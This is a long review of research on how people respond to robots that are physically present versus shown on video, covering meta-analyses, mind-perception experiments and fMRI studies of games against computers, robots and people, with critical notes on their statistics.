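*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct meta-analysis of whether people respond differently to a real robot than to a depiction of one. The question matters in practice because many researchers cannot afford a robot and use videos, pictures or simulations instead. Many of the field's questionnaires were also validated that way. If people do respond differently to a real robot, much of what the field believes is in doubt.

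Two meta-analyses by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch examined whether humanlike robots get better responses from people. The 2021 analysis found no significant difference in the benefit of humanlike design between robots that were physically present and robots that were not. The 2023 analysis found better outcomes for physical robots on objective measures but not on subjective ones. Objective measures record behavior a researcher can observe, such as gaze or interaction time, while subjective measures are mostly self-reports. This split would fit the book-moving experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, in which people did more of what the robot asked when it was in the room. Both meta-analyses are about the benefits of humanlike design, so they provide only indirect evidence about physical presence.

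Esterwood and colleagues searched four databases in May and June 2024. Removing duplicates left 632 records, and screening titles and abstracts cut these to 84. They added 58 from earlier reviews, including Li's and Deng and colleagues', and kept 77 publications after reading the full texts. Each publication had to compare a robot in the room with a version that was not, on the same outcome. They excluded telepresence robots, comparisons between drastically different robots, and studies in which nobody interacted directly with a robot. The last rule would seem to exclude experiments like the one with Roboy, whose audience only watched.

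They then grouped the outcomes into 16 categories and analyzed three: anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement. Engagement here means a person's intention to keep up a connection with the robot while doing a task. Twelve studies reported enough statistics on anthropomorphism, 12 on social presence and 10 on engagement.

Their common scale was the correlation coefficient, r, which here measures how closely people's ratings are related to which version of the robot they met. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the version made no difference.

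They also corrected each correlation for the reliability of the questionnaire. If people's answers to a questionnaire's items are inconsistent with one another, some of the variation in their scores is noise, which makes a real relationship look weaker. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.81, for example, an observed correlation of 0.18 becomes 0.18 ÷ 0.9 = 0.20. The correction makes small effects a little larger and leaves zero at zero, so it can't explain why the averages came out small.

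Finally, Esterwood and colleagues repeated each analysis with one study left out at a time and dropped any study whose result fell too far from the rest. This removed one study of anthropomorphism, three of social presence and one of engagement. Two of the removed papers report the interview with Pearl, a conference paper in the anthropomorphism analysis and a journal article in the social presence analysis. Esterwood and colleagues report that putting the outliers back did not significantly change the results.

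The table gives the averages. The 95 percent interval is roughly the range of average effects compatible with the data, and an effect is not significant if its interval includes zero. The d column gives each interval in standard deviations. I² is the percentage of the variation between studies that sampling error doesn't explain.

| Outcome | Studies (people) | Average r | 95% interval for r | The same interval as d | I² |
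|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 (642) | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 | −0.36 to 0.31 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 (376) | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 (402) | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | −0.90 to 0.08 | 75% |

None of the three averages is significant. Esterwood and colleagues concluded that a robot shown on a screen or in virtual reality is a viable alternative to one in the room, and that researchers should now study when the two differ instead of whether they do.

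The running text of the article does not define what a negative correlation means. It most likely means lower scores for the robot that was not physically present, because the tables label their rows by the non-physical version, and most individual experiments that found a difference in social presence found more of it when the robot was in the room. The direction hardly matters for anthropomorphism, where the interval is almost symmetrical around zero, but it does matter for the other two outcomes. If this reading is right, both of their averages lean toward the robot in the room, as the earlier reviews would predict, but not by enough to rule out chance.

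### Which effects remain possible

Correlations make effects look smaller than they are to most readers. Psychologists often use Cohen's d instead, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

The anthropomorphism interval runs from r = −0.178 to r = 0.151. Converted with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²), it runs from d = −0.36 to d = 0.31. The data are therefore compatible with an average effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

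On the seven-point scale that visitors used to rate Roboy, a third of a standard deviation is about a third of a point. Someone choosing a robot for a reception desk can ignore a difference that small, but it may matter to a researcher comparing an experiment that showed people a video with one that put the robot in front of them. An experimenter would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The studies of anthropomorphism in the meta-analysis had an average of 63 people in total per study.

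The results for social presence and engagement are much less precise. Their intervals extend to almost a full standard deviation in what seems to be the direction favoring a physically present robot. The average for engagement, −0.19, corresponds to a d of −0.39, which is larger than any value in the interval for anthropomorphism. It counts as a null result only because nine varied studies are not enough to estimate it precisely.

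Combining screens and virtual reality may also hide a difference between them. Esterwood and colleagues calculated separate averages for social presence. The average across the four studies that used virtual reality was almost exactly zero (r = −0.001), with a very wide interval. Across the seven that used screens, it was −0.25, or about half a standard deviation, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.04. The screen result, which matters most to anyone who runs experiments with videos, falls just short of significance. With so few studies, the analysis can't settle whether the two averages differ. Esterwood and colleagues argue that the type of display is unlikely to matter because neither average is significant, but two non-significant results can still differ from each other.

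Showing that two things are equivalent takes more than a null result. A researcher has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The average for anthropomorphism would pass with a limit of half a standard deviation but fail with a limit of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The averages for social presence and engagement would fail with either limit.

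### Why the studies disagree with one another

The I² values in the table are high. I² estimates how much of the variation in results is left after allowing for the fact that each study samples different people. It is 64 percent for anthropomorphism, 75 percent for engagement and 79 percent for social presence. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from real differences between the studies, such as the robots, tasks, questionnaires or people, so each average probably combines effects of different sizes.

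Suppose that being in the room with a robot raises people's ratings by half a standard deviation when the robot hands them things and lowers them by the same amount when it is clumsy up close. A meta-analysis with equal numbers of each kind of study would find an average effect of zero, but the advice to use videos freely would be wrong for both kinds.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the real effects might vary. For anthropomorphism, the variance of the correlations was 0.049. If 64 percent of that variance is real, the real effects have a variance of about 0.031 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. About 95 percent of them would fall between correlations of −0.37 and 0.34, equivalent to a difference of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation in either direction. An estimate from 11 studies is imprecise, but it shows that presence can have large effects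 in particular experiments even when the average effect is near zero.

Dropping outliers makes this harder to see. When studies measure different effects, an extreme result may be a mistake, or it may come from the kind of situation where presence matters most. In the social presence analysis, dropping outliers removed a quarter of the studies, and the rest still disagreed more than those in either of the other two analyses.

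Esterwood and colleagues tested whether the type of display or, for engagement, the type of measure explained the disagreement, and neither did. Objective measures of engagement averaged −0.17 and subjective ones −0.08, neither of them significant. This conflicts with the 2023 result of Roesler and colleagues for objective measures, but the interval for the five objective studies of engagement, from −0.61 to 0.26, was too wide to rule out an effect in either direction.

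One problem is that the studies use the same term for different things. Nearly every study of social presence used its own measure, and so did every study of engagement. Some measured how long people interacted, and others asked them how involved they felt. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, object to a similar use of "attachment" in research on robots, where it can mean liking a robot, trusting it or spending more time with it. Averaging results across different measures is reasonable only if physical presence affects them all in much the same way.

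Touch may be another source. In *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?*, Lee and colleagues (2006) found that a physical body increased a robot's social presence only when people could touch it. If that holds generally, a meta-analysis that mixes robots people can touch with robots they can only look at will combine a real effect with none. It would also make what Li called presence more specific. Nobody can touch a robot on a video feed, so the chance to touch it may be much of what people gain by being in the same room.

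Esterwood and colleagues take their results to support the idea that what a robot does and how it responds can create social presence whether or not it is physically there. That may be true, but their analysis compared robots in different places, not robots that behaved differently, so finding no reliable effect of physical presence doesn't show that behavior has an effect.

The older surveys and the newer averages also disagree less than they seem to, because they cover partly different outcomes. The strongest results in Li's survey were for persuasion, performance and how positively people saw the robot, and Esterwood and colleagues analyzed three other outcomes. A physically present robot might well be more persuasive without seeming any more human.

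*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis available as a preprint, combines 30 studies with 1,944 participants to examine acceptance, which includes trust, attitudes, enjoyment, anxiety and actual use. The overall correlation between physical presence and acceptance was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, so a large average effect is very unlikely. The average correlations for the separate parts of acceptance ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, and none was significant. Here too, results varied between studies more than sampling error would explain, and neither the type of display, the setting, the person's role nor the type of measure accounted for the variation.

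### Mind attribution is missing from the averages

None of these surveys and meta-analyses shows whether people see more of a mind in a robot that is in the room. The closest outcome is anthropomorphism, which the studies measured only by self-report, mostly with custom questions or parts of the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales for robots. But people can rate a robot highly on human likeness, social presence or engagement and still think it has no mind.

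These averages could therefore miss an effect on how people see robots' minds in the same experiments. For example, being in the room with a robot might make people more likely to think it can plan, because they see it steer around a chair, but no more likely to think it can feel pain. A general score for human likeness would capture little of that effect.

Studies that measure mind attribution have mostly been combined to answer questions other than how physical presence affects it. Koban and Banks, in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalyzed six studies with a total of 967 participants to examine how perceiving mental capacities in a social robot relates to ascribing a mind to it. The review by Thellman and colleagues addresses mental states directly, but it collates findings and does not give an average effect of presence. *Mind Perception in HRI*, a study of robots with different behavioral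 styles, notes that researchers have related mind attribution to perceived physical presence, citing individual studies. No meta-analysis, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to compare how much mind people attribute to the same robot in the room and on a screen.

A meta-analysis of how a robot's physical presence affects whether people see a mind in it would need studies that measure perceived agency and experience separately, distinguish direct questions from implicit measures, and use the same robot and behavior with and without physical presence. The current evidence consists of individual experiments, few of which were large enough to detect an effect of a third of a standard deviation.

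## A puzzle-playing robot judged on video and in person

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot's introduction and its behavior affect how much of a mind people see in it, first online with a picture and videos, then in a laboratory with the robot itself. Most comparisons of a robot in the room with a robot on a screen instead ask how human, likable or close it seems. Both effects were clear online, but neither was significant in the laboratory. The researchers had not set out to compare the two settings, though, and the comparison is weaker than these results suggest.

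The researchers programmed a NAO, a small humanoid robot, to play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one pole to another. They made it a two-player game in which the person and the robot took turns. The disks were too large for NAO to lift, so on its turns it told the person which disk to move. No hidden operator was involved. NAO located the disks by color with its head camera, and a search program worked out the shortest solution, so its comments on people's moves responded to what they had actually done.

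### Giving the robot more or less of a mind

The researchers wrote two descriptions of NAO that conveyed the same facts and presented it as a teacher, but one was meant to suggest more of a mind than the other. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 78 people saw a photograph of NAO with one of the descriptions and rated the robot's mental capacities from 1 (not capable at all) to 5 (extremely capable). The capacities came from the survey by Gray and colleagues, but the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score that combines agency and experience.

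People who read the high-mind description gave an average rating of 2.79, compared with 2.14 among those who read the low-mind description (p < 0.001). The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.76).

For the second manipulation the researchers programmed a social and a non-social version of the robot.

| Feature | Social version | Non-social version |
|---|---|---|
| Way of talking about the players | Says "we" | Uses the third person |
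| Feedback on moves | Positive or negative | States whether the move was optimal |
| Phrases | At least three variations of each | One for each situation |
| Gestures | Points, waves, nods, scratches its head | Points |
| Gaze | Moves between the person and the game | Stays on the game |
| Remark about the game | It really enjoys playing | The participant is the 27th person to play |

The versions differ in many ways, and any of these differences could produce an effect. The remark about enjoyment is a special case because pleasure is one of the capacities in the original survey, so participants who believe the remark will already have one of the answers.

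Another group from the same website watched one version on video. A 40-second clip showed NAO introducing itself and explaining the rules, and a longer clip showed three scenes from a game against an experimenter, whose hand was the only part viewers saw. The social robot averaged 2.39 and the non-social robot 1.79 (p = 0.002, d = 0.82).

That result comes from only 62 of the 232 people who completed the survey, because the other 170 failed an attention check. Viewers saw the opening clip of their version before the first checks, so the clip may have influenced who stayed in the sample.

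### The same robot in the laboratory

Wallkötter and colleagues then recruited 100 students at Uppsala University and analyzed the answers of 99. They randomly assigned each student to one of the four combinations of description and behavior. Students read the description on a laptop, played the game with NAO, and then filled in the mind questionnaire, a scale of moral concern for robots and the Godspeed questionnaire. A session took about 25 minutes, compared with 5 minutes online.

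| Manipulation | Setting | Low-mind or non-social | High-mind or social | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Online, with a photograph | 2.14 | 2.79 | 0.65 |
| Description | In person | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.19 |
| Behavior | Online, on video | 1.79 | 2.39 | 0.60 |
| Behavior | In person | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.19 |

The researchers tested the three questionnaires together and found no significant effect of the description (p = 0.534), the behavior (p = 0.344) or the combination of the two (p = 0.552). A joint test can miss an effect on a single outcome, but the mind ratings alone would not have reached significance either, because a difference of 0.19 with this much variation between people gives a p-value of about 0.23.

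They had also predicted that behavior would matter more than the description when the two conflicted. The averages lean that way, but chance could easily produce the pattern. The high-mind description added 0.33 points for students who met the non-social robot and only 0.07 for those who met the social one.

Neither manipulation changed moral concern or the Godspeed scores much. Across the 99 students, mind ratings correlated at 0.41 with moral concern and at 0.53 with the Godspeed scores, so mind ratings and Godspeed scores shared only a little over a quarter of their variation.

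### Whether the room weakened the effects

The effect of behavior was about a third as large in person as on video, but both estimates are imprecise. The published averages and standard deviations imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 0.23 to 0.97 points on video and −0.12 to 0.50 in person, so a true effect of 0.4 points in both settings would fit the data.

The laboratory experiment would almost certainly have detected effects as large as the online ones, so either the effects were smaller in person or the online experiments overestimated them, as small experiments with clear results often do. But the laboratory experiment doesn't show that behavior has no effect in person. With 50 people per version, it had roughly a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

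An effect can be significant in one setting and not in another without differing reliably between them. After seeing their results, Wallkötter and colleagues tested whether the effect of each manipulation depended on the setting, by pooling the laboratory data with each online experiment in turn. This interaction was not significant for the description (p = 0.069) or for behavior (p = 0.107). Both differences are in the same direction, but the two tests include the same 99 students, so they aren't independent. The researchers call for a larger follow-up and suggest that it would need over 200 people.

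Their tentative explanation is that meeting a robot in person gives people many more sources of information about its mind, so any single one counts for less. Someone who has played a whole game with NAO has watched it follow the moves and correct mistakes, whereas someone who has read about it has only a paragraph and a photograph.

They thought it unlikely that the game had distracted students from the robot. The students read the description before the game began, so the game could not have distracted them from it. The time students took to finish also did not correlate significantly with their mind ratings (0.11, p = 0.236). However, time is a poor measure of attention to the robot, since a slow player may just be bad at the puzzle.

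The order of events suggests a simpler explanation for why the description lost influence in the laboratory. Online, the photograph, text and questions were on a single page, so people could reread the text while they answered. In the laboratory, a whole game came between the text and the questions. The text might have lost influence in the same way if people had watched a long video before answering, in which case the robot's physical presence would not be the cause.

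The two groups also differed in age: the students were mostly in their early to mid-twenties, while the people who watched the videos averaged almost 39. Wallkötter and colleagues set aside age, gender and technical background because none of them correlated with the students' mind ratings, but a lack of correlation among students is weak evidence about people 15 years older. The online participants also only watched, while the students played. A clean test would randomly assign people to play the same game with the robot either in person or over a video link.

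### The non-social robot gained most

Ratings were higher in person (2.40) than on video (2.12), and the effect of setting was significant in the pooled analysis (p = 0.012). Wallkötter and colleagues say this could mean people see more of a mind in a robot that is physically present, but that only a more rigorous experiment could settle it.

People who saw only a picture and a description of the robot gave an average rating of 2.46, which does not differ significantly from the laboratory average (p = 0.667). This is evidence against the idea that presence by itself raised ratings, because the robot in the room should then have been rated higher than the photograph. Everyone in the laboratory had also read a description of NAO, half of them the one that suggested more of a mind, whereas the people who watched the videos had read neither description.

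The effect of behavior was smaller in person because the non-social robot's rating rose from 1.79 on video to 2.31, while the social robot's rose only from 2.39 to 2.50. One possibility is that a body in the room makes people see at least some mind in even a dull robot. Another is that people came to respect the non-social robot's play. The non-social NAO still spoke, pointed and could determine whether each move was the best one, and people who played a full game had far more opportunity to notice this than people who saw three short scenes.

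The ratings in person were consistent but averaged 2.40, which is below the middle of a five-point scale, although Wallkötter and colleagues describe them as consistently high.

### A live robot and a live actor behind a screen

*Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) found that a live robot's behavior affected how people judged its mind, but only for experience. This suggests that a real encounter doesn't generally hide the effect of behavior. In the study, 160 people aged 18 to 73 sat in front of a 55-inch screen that could switch between opaque and transparent. Behind it stood either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a human actor. The screen cleared for six seconds while the robot or the actor performed an action, then turned opaque and showed two options, such as "High Agency" and "Low Agency". Participants clicked one with a mouse.

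Four of the actions communicated something (waving, saluting, blowing a kiss and playing peek-a-boo), and four did not (drinking, jogging, driving and shooting an arrow). A hidden operator controlled Pepper. Before the task, the researchers taught participants what agency and experience mean. Each participant judged both performers on both dimensions. This design is more sensitive than comparing separate groups because each person serves as their own control.

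The researchers recorded people's answers, response times and mouse paths. A path that bends toward the option a person doesn't choose is a sign of hesitation. The table has pairs of p-values because the researchers measured this bend in two ways.

| Measure | Robot compared with human | Communicative compared with other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: share of "high" answers | No significant difference (p = 0.248) | No significant difference (p = 0.063) |
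| Agency: time to answer | Slower for the robot (p < 0.001) | Slower (p < 0.001) |
| Agency: mouse path | No significant difference (p = 0.058, 0.206) | More hesitant (p = 0.018, 0.011) |
| Experience: share of "high" answers | Lower for the robot (p = 0.015) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Experience: time to answer | Slower for the robot (p < 0.001) | No difference (p = 1) |
| Experience: mouse path | No significant difference (p = 0.082, 0.058) | No significant difference (p = 0.058, 0.21) |

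The equal shares for agency may reflect judgments about the actions rather than about Pepper. In *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception*, which reports on the 55 participants aged 18 to 35, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) explain that people decided whether what they saw required a high or low capacity. Someone could reasonably answer that shooting an arrow requires high agency whoever does it.

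Among those 55 people, the robot got more "High Agency" answers than the human actor (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that people had expected little of the robot, and they quote one who exclaimed that it could do everything a human can. If so, people judged the robot and the actor by different standards. Jogging on the spot is impressive for a robot but ordinary for a person, so people could rate it "high" for Pepper and "low" for the actor without thinking that Pepper plans more than a human does.

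The researchers call the whole task implicit, but choosing between "high" and "low" is a deliberate answer, and only the timing and the mouse path are indirect signs. Slower answers are also hard to interpret. People took longer to judge the robot than the human on both dimensions, even on agency, where their answers for the two were similar. That may mean they were less ready to see a mind in the robot. It may equally mean that they had a settled view of people but had never had to decide how much feeling a robot needs for an action such as blowing a kiss.

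After this task, the same 160 people gave explicit ratings, from 1 to 7, of 12 statements such as "This human/robot can feel hunger" (Pekçetin, Acarturk and Urgen, 2024, *Investigating Mind Perception in HRI through Real-Time Implicit and Explicit Measurements*). They had already sorted each performer's actions on both dimensions, which may have influenced their ratings.

The project's doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Mind Perception in Human-Robot Interaction* (Pekçetin, 2024), reports that people attributed more mental capacity to the human than to the robot in both the explicit ratings and the implicit task. Response times and mouse paths also showed effects that did not appear in the ratings, particularly for action type and agency. Personality and other individual traits had only weak influences, but younger participants were more likely to attribute mental states to the robot. This fits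 the agency answers, in which the robot ranked above the human among people under 36 but not in the whole sample.

The thesis describes the human's advantage as consistent, but the conference paper found no such advantage in the agency answers. The two findings are compatible if people thought the human somewhat more capable but still labeled both performers "high" or both "low". A choice between two options often misses a difference that a seven-point rating can show.

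The experiment had no video condition, so it can't show what Pepper's physical presence contributed. Pekçetin and colleagues suggest that presence might have raised the robot's agency scores, and they name an online version of the study as a next step. The nearest comparison is an earlier experiment by Imge Saltik and colleagues that used videos of actions. In that experiment, the type of action affected agency ratings but not experience ratings. With live performers, Pekçetin and colleagues found that it affected experience ratings but not agency ratings. Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that a robot's behavior affects a different dimension in person, not that it matters less. But they used different participants and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

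### Saying outright that a robot has a mind

The questions described so far were about the robot's mental capacities, not whether it had a mind. Koban and Banks reanalyzed six studies that included both kinds of question. All six used the same humanoid robot, a Robothespian called Ray that a hidden operator controlled. Participants rated 20 of Ray's capacities from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind.

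The ratings fall into three groups: the capacity to feel, such as feeling happy; basic capacities for dealing with the world, such as moving on its own; and social and moral capacities, such as telling right from wrong. Koban and Banks calculated how much each group of ratings changed the odds of a yes with the other two held constant. Each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds by 1.76 (p < 0.001), enough to raise an even chance of a yes to about 64 percent. Each extra point for basic capacities multiplied the odds by 1.40 (p = 0.001). Social and moral capacities made no significant difference (1.08, p = 0.335).

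When people judge whether a robot has a mind, its apparent capacity to feel seems to matter more than its competence. In the experiment by Pekçetin and colleagues, Pepper matched the human actor on agency but scored lower on experience, so people who thought its actions required as much agency as a person's might still have denied that it had a mind.

The ratings predict only moderately well whether someone will say that Ray has a mind. Given one person who said yes and one who said no, the statistical model would correctly identify which one said yes between 65 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the study. Koban and Banks point out that people also distinguish humans from robots by criteria such as origin or having a soul, so someone can believe a robot has many capacities and still say it has no mind. Conversely, about half of the participants said that Ray had a mind, even though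 the average rating for feeling was below the middle of the scale in all six studies.

The analysis can't show which judgment comes first. People may notice apparent feelings and conclude that the robot has a mind, or decide that it has a mind and then rate its feelings higher to match. Both judgments are also explicit, and rating a robot's happiness is only a little less direct than saying whether it has a mind. These studies didn't test whether a slow response or a wavering mouse movement predicts that someone will say the robot has a mind.

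Koban and Banks found much the same link between feeling and mind whether people had met Ray live or seen it on video. Two of the studies gave Ray the same kind of tests of whether it could work out what others think, one on video and one in person. But the live group rated its capacity to feel about a point higher (3.73 against 2.68), while the ratings for basic capacities were almost identical (5.50 and 5.53).

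The published table very probably reverses the yes and no columns for the video study. It lists 88 yes and 37 no, which would put the video study well ahead of the live one, where 53 percent said yes. But the regression on the video data starts from log odds of −0.87, which corresponds to 37 yes and 88 no, and in the other five studies the starting log odds match the table. With the columns corrected, about 30 percent of the video study's participants said that Ray had a mind.

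On that reading, people who met Ray in person were more willing to see feelings in it and to say that it had a mind. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the live or video study. The live participants were university students with an average age of 20, while the video participants were students and online workers with an average age of 33. Pekçetin found that younger people attribute more mental states to robots, so age could account for some of the gap.

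## The same game against a computer, two robots and a person

Brain activity, like response times and mouse paths, is an indirect sign of how people judge a robot. In *Can Machines Think?* (2008), Krach, Hegel and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played a simple game against a computer, two robots and a person. The researchers focused on brain regions that tend to respond when people think about someone else's thoughts. All four opponents secretly played at random, so any difference in people's responses had to come from what they believed about the opponent, not from how it played.

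Earlier experiments had used the same trick with only a person and a computer. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, describes games in which the play was identical whether people thought they faced a person or a computer. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active when they thought they were playing a person. Krach and colleagues added two robots as intermediate opponents.

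### A game with two conflicting goals

The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The study's version used different point values.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
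|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 20 points each | Participant 10, opponent 20 |
| Participant defects | Participant 20, opponent 10 | 0 points each |

The researchers told participants to win each series of games and also reach a high score. Cooperating was better for the score, because it never earned less than defecting and earned more against an opponent who defected, but defecting was better for winning, because a defector never fell behind. Because the two goals conflicted, participants had a reason to guess the opponent's next move.

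The 20 participants were all men, with an average age of 24.5. Before the scan, each sat at a table with his four opponents, which the researchers had chosen to be increasingly humanlike:

- an ordinary laptop;
- a "functional" robot, two Lego arms that could only press keys;
- BARTHOC Jr., a robot with a movable face and five-fingered hands that looked like a five-year-old child;
- a man from the research team.

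A dummy cable ran from the participant's laptop to the opponents' laptops. During practice, the robots and the man pressed their keys whenever the participant believed he was playing them. The researchers then pretended to connect the cable to the scanner in the next room.

In the scanner, each participant saw a picture identifying his opponent for two seconds, then only a crosshair and the running scores during nine games of 2.5 seconds each. He played ten of these blocks against each opponent, plus baseline blocks in which he pressed the two buttons alternately instead of playing. In questionnaires, all 20 men said they believed they had played real opponents. They defected about 60 percent of the time against each opponent, and neither their choices (p = 0.85) nor their speed (p = 0.98) differed significantly between opponents.

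Krach and colleagues attribute the differences they found to the opponents' appearance, but the opponents differed in other ways too. During pauses in the practice session, BARTHOC Jr. turned toward whoever was playing, while the laptop never moved. Participants also knew that the man was human, regardless of how he looked. The design therefore measures the combined effect of everything participants knew or believed about each opponent, including its appearance.

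### Activity that rose with human likeness

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain cell activity. Krach and colleagues numbered the opponents from 1 for the computer to 4 for the man and searched the brain for places where activity rose in step with the numbers. One was the right temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), a region above and behind the ear (t = 6.83, where t compares an effect with its uncertainty). The only other was in the medial frontal cortex (t = 4.49). Both belong to the mentalizing network, the regions that most reliably respond when people reason about other minds. When the researchers reversed the numbers, they found no such places, even with a looser threshold.

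The right TPJ was more active than at baseline against every opponent, including the computer. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex passed the strict threshold only against BARTHOC Jr. and the man, but some appeared against the other two at a looser threshold.

The ranking of opponents from least to most humanlike was an assumption. Krach and colleagues wrote that they knew of no established method for measuring how humanlike an opponent seems, though participants rated BARTHOC Jr. as far more humanlike in appearance than the Lego robot (p < 0.0001). The researchers compared each opponent with the baseline, not with the next one in the ranking, so it is uncertain whether activity rose at every step.

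Ratings after the scan also rose with how humanlike the opponent was, both for how much fun participants had (F = 19.06, p < 0.0001) and for how intelligent they judged the opponent (F = 9.21, p < 0.005). They rated BARTHOC Jr. as competitive as the man, and more competitive than the computer or the Lego robot. One participant complained that BARTHOC Jr. "always knows what I am playing", though it was playing at random. Some participants waved to it after the scan, but nobody waved to the laptop or the Lego robot.

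Intelligence is the rating closest to agency. None of the questions was about experience, such as whether an opponent minded losing.

### What activity in a brain region can show

Krach and colleagues concluded that the more humanlike something seems, the more people model its mind. This conclusion depends on inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, which is risky. Many experiments show that the TPJ responds when people think about minds, but other processes may activate it too, so people are not necessarily thinking about minds whenever it responds.

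Suppose, for example, that a brain region responds in 80 percent of tasks that involve thinking about minds and in 40 percent of tasks that don't, and that the two kinds of task are equally common. Out of 100 tasks, the region would respond in 40 that involve thinking about minds and in 20 that don't. Seeing it respond would therefore raise the probability that a task involves thinking about minds from 50 percent to 67 percent, which is real evidence but far from proof.

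The regions in this experiment also have other functions. Krach and colleagues connect the TPJ with perceiving how living things move, watching where people look, and telling one's own actions from those of others. They suggest that some of the TPJ activity came from participants mentally simulating the key presses they had watched in the practice session. The laptop had pressed no keys, while the man had pressed them with human hands, so simulation alone might produce a similar gradient. Abu Akel and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, note evidence that the TPJ and part of the medial prefrontal cortex have "mirroring properties", which usually means that they respond both when a person performs an action and when that person watches someone else perform it.

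Using the same game for all four opponents makes the inference safer, because reading the scores and pressing the buttons were the same every time and so can't explain the differences. Enjoyment can't be ruled out, because fun rose across the opponents in the same order as brain activity. People may pay closer attention to a game they enjoy, and they may enjoy a game more because they are trying to outwit somebody.

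Even if the activity reflects reasoning about an opponent, it need not reflect a belief that the opponent has a mind. The participants were trying to predict the next move, and they could take the intentional stance toward a Lego robot to do so without believing that it wanted to win. Krach and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that these regions may help people reason about the hidden states of any system, human or not. A mechanic, for example, reasons about hidden states when working out why an engine stalls.

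Better comparisons could narrow the possibilities. In a competitive game, Abu Akel and colleagues separately varied whether players believed their opponent was a human or a computer and whether they believed it responded freely or followed a script. *Social cognition in the age of human–robot interaction* (Henschel, Hortensius and Cross, 2020) calls for finer-grained analyses that compare robots with humans, animals, tools and objects. If the TPJ responded to a robot much as it does to a power drill, its activity would be weak evidence that people see a mind in the robot.

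The experiment also can't support Krach and colleagues' conclusion that this model-building happens "irrespective of its behavioural responses". They gave every opponent the same random play so that it could not influence the results. The experiment therefore shows that what people believe they are playing against matters when play is the same, but it can't show that play makes no difference, because play never varied.

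### Forty-two men and a more expressive machine

Members of the neuroscientist Emily Cross's research group set out to replicate the gradient in *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024). They scanned 42 men as the men played rock-paper-scissors against a woman, a humanoid robot, a machinelike robot and a computer. The humanoid robot had a head, torso, arms and hands. The machinelike robot had a forklift, and its only humanlike feature was its expressive pixelated eyes.

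Participants met all four opponents and played one real round against each. In the scanner they saw what they thought was live video of the opponent before and after each series of three games, but every clip was prerecorded. While they played, the screen looked the same for every opponent, and the researchers arranged for each man to win and lose equally often against all four. Six participants doubted that the videos were live, but excluding them did not change the findings.

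Before the experiment, the researchers registered their prediction that activity in the mentalizing network would rise from the computer to the machinelike robot to the humanoid robot to the person. This straight-line trend was significant in the TPJ on both sides of the brain, in part of the left frontal lobe, and in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a neighboring region that responds to social interaction. Jastrzab and colleagues describe the result as confirming that people attribute more of a mind to more humanlike opponents.

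In the detailed comparisons, however, the person mostly accounted for the trend, and neither robot differed significantly from the computer during play in any of the regions the researchers had selected. In the right TPJ, where Krach and colleagues had found their strongest gradient, the response to the person differed from the response to either robot but not from the response to the computer. Activity in the selected regions did not rise above its resting level, even during play against the person. Jastrzab and colleagues suggest this may be because the game was demanding, or because people lying idle in a scanner let their minds wander to other people, which would raise the resting level.

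A straight-line trend can be significant without a gradient because the test multiplies the average response to each opponent by a weight and adds up the results.

| Opponent | Weight if human likeness matters | Weight if socialness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | −3 | −3 |
| Machinelike robot | −1 | 1 |
| Humanoid robot | 1 | −1 |
| Person | 3 | 3 |

If all three machines evoked a response of 0 and the person a response of 1, the total would be 3, well above zero. The straight line would account for 60 percent of the variation between the four averages, even though the machines did not differ. The trend is therefore good evidence that the person stood out, but weak evidence that a humanlike shape makes the response to a robot more like the response to a person.

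### How the researchers compared socialness with human likeness

The last column of the table comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. After the scan, participants rated each opponent from 0 to 10 on questions including fun, competitiveness and sympathy for the opponent when it lost. These three ratings followed a straight line more closely when the machinelike robot, rather than the humanlike one, was ranked next to the person. Jastrzab and colleagues called this order "socialness" and found that it gave a stronger trend in the brain data than human likeness did. They concluded that perceived socialness may matter at least as much as human likeness for mind attribution.

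The researchers assumed the order of human likeness and took the order of socialness from the three ratings. Participants did not rate how humanlike the opponents were, so ratings of the two qualities cannot be correlated. But the two sets of weights correlate at 0.8, because the computer and the person have the same positions in both, and only the robot that comes next to the person differs.

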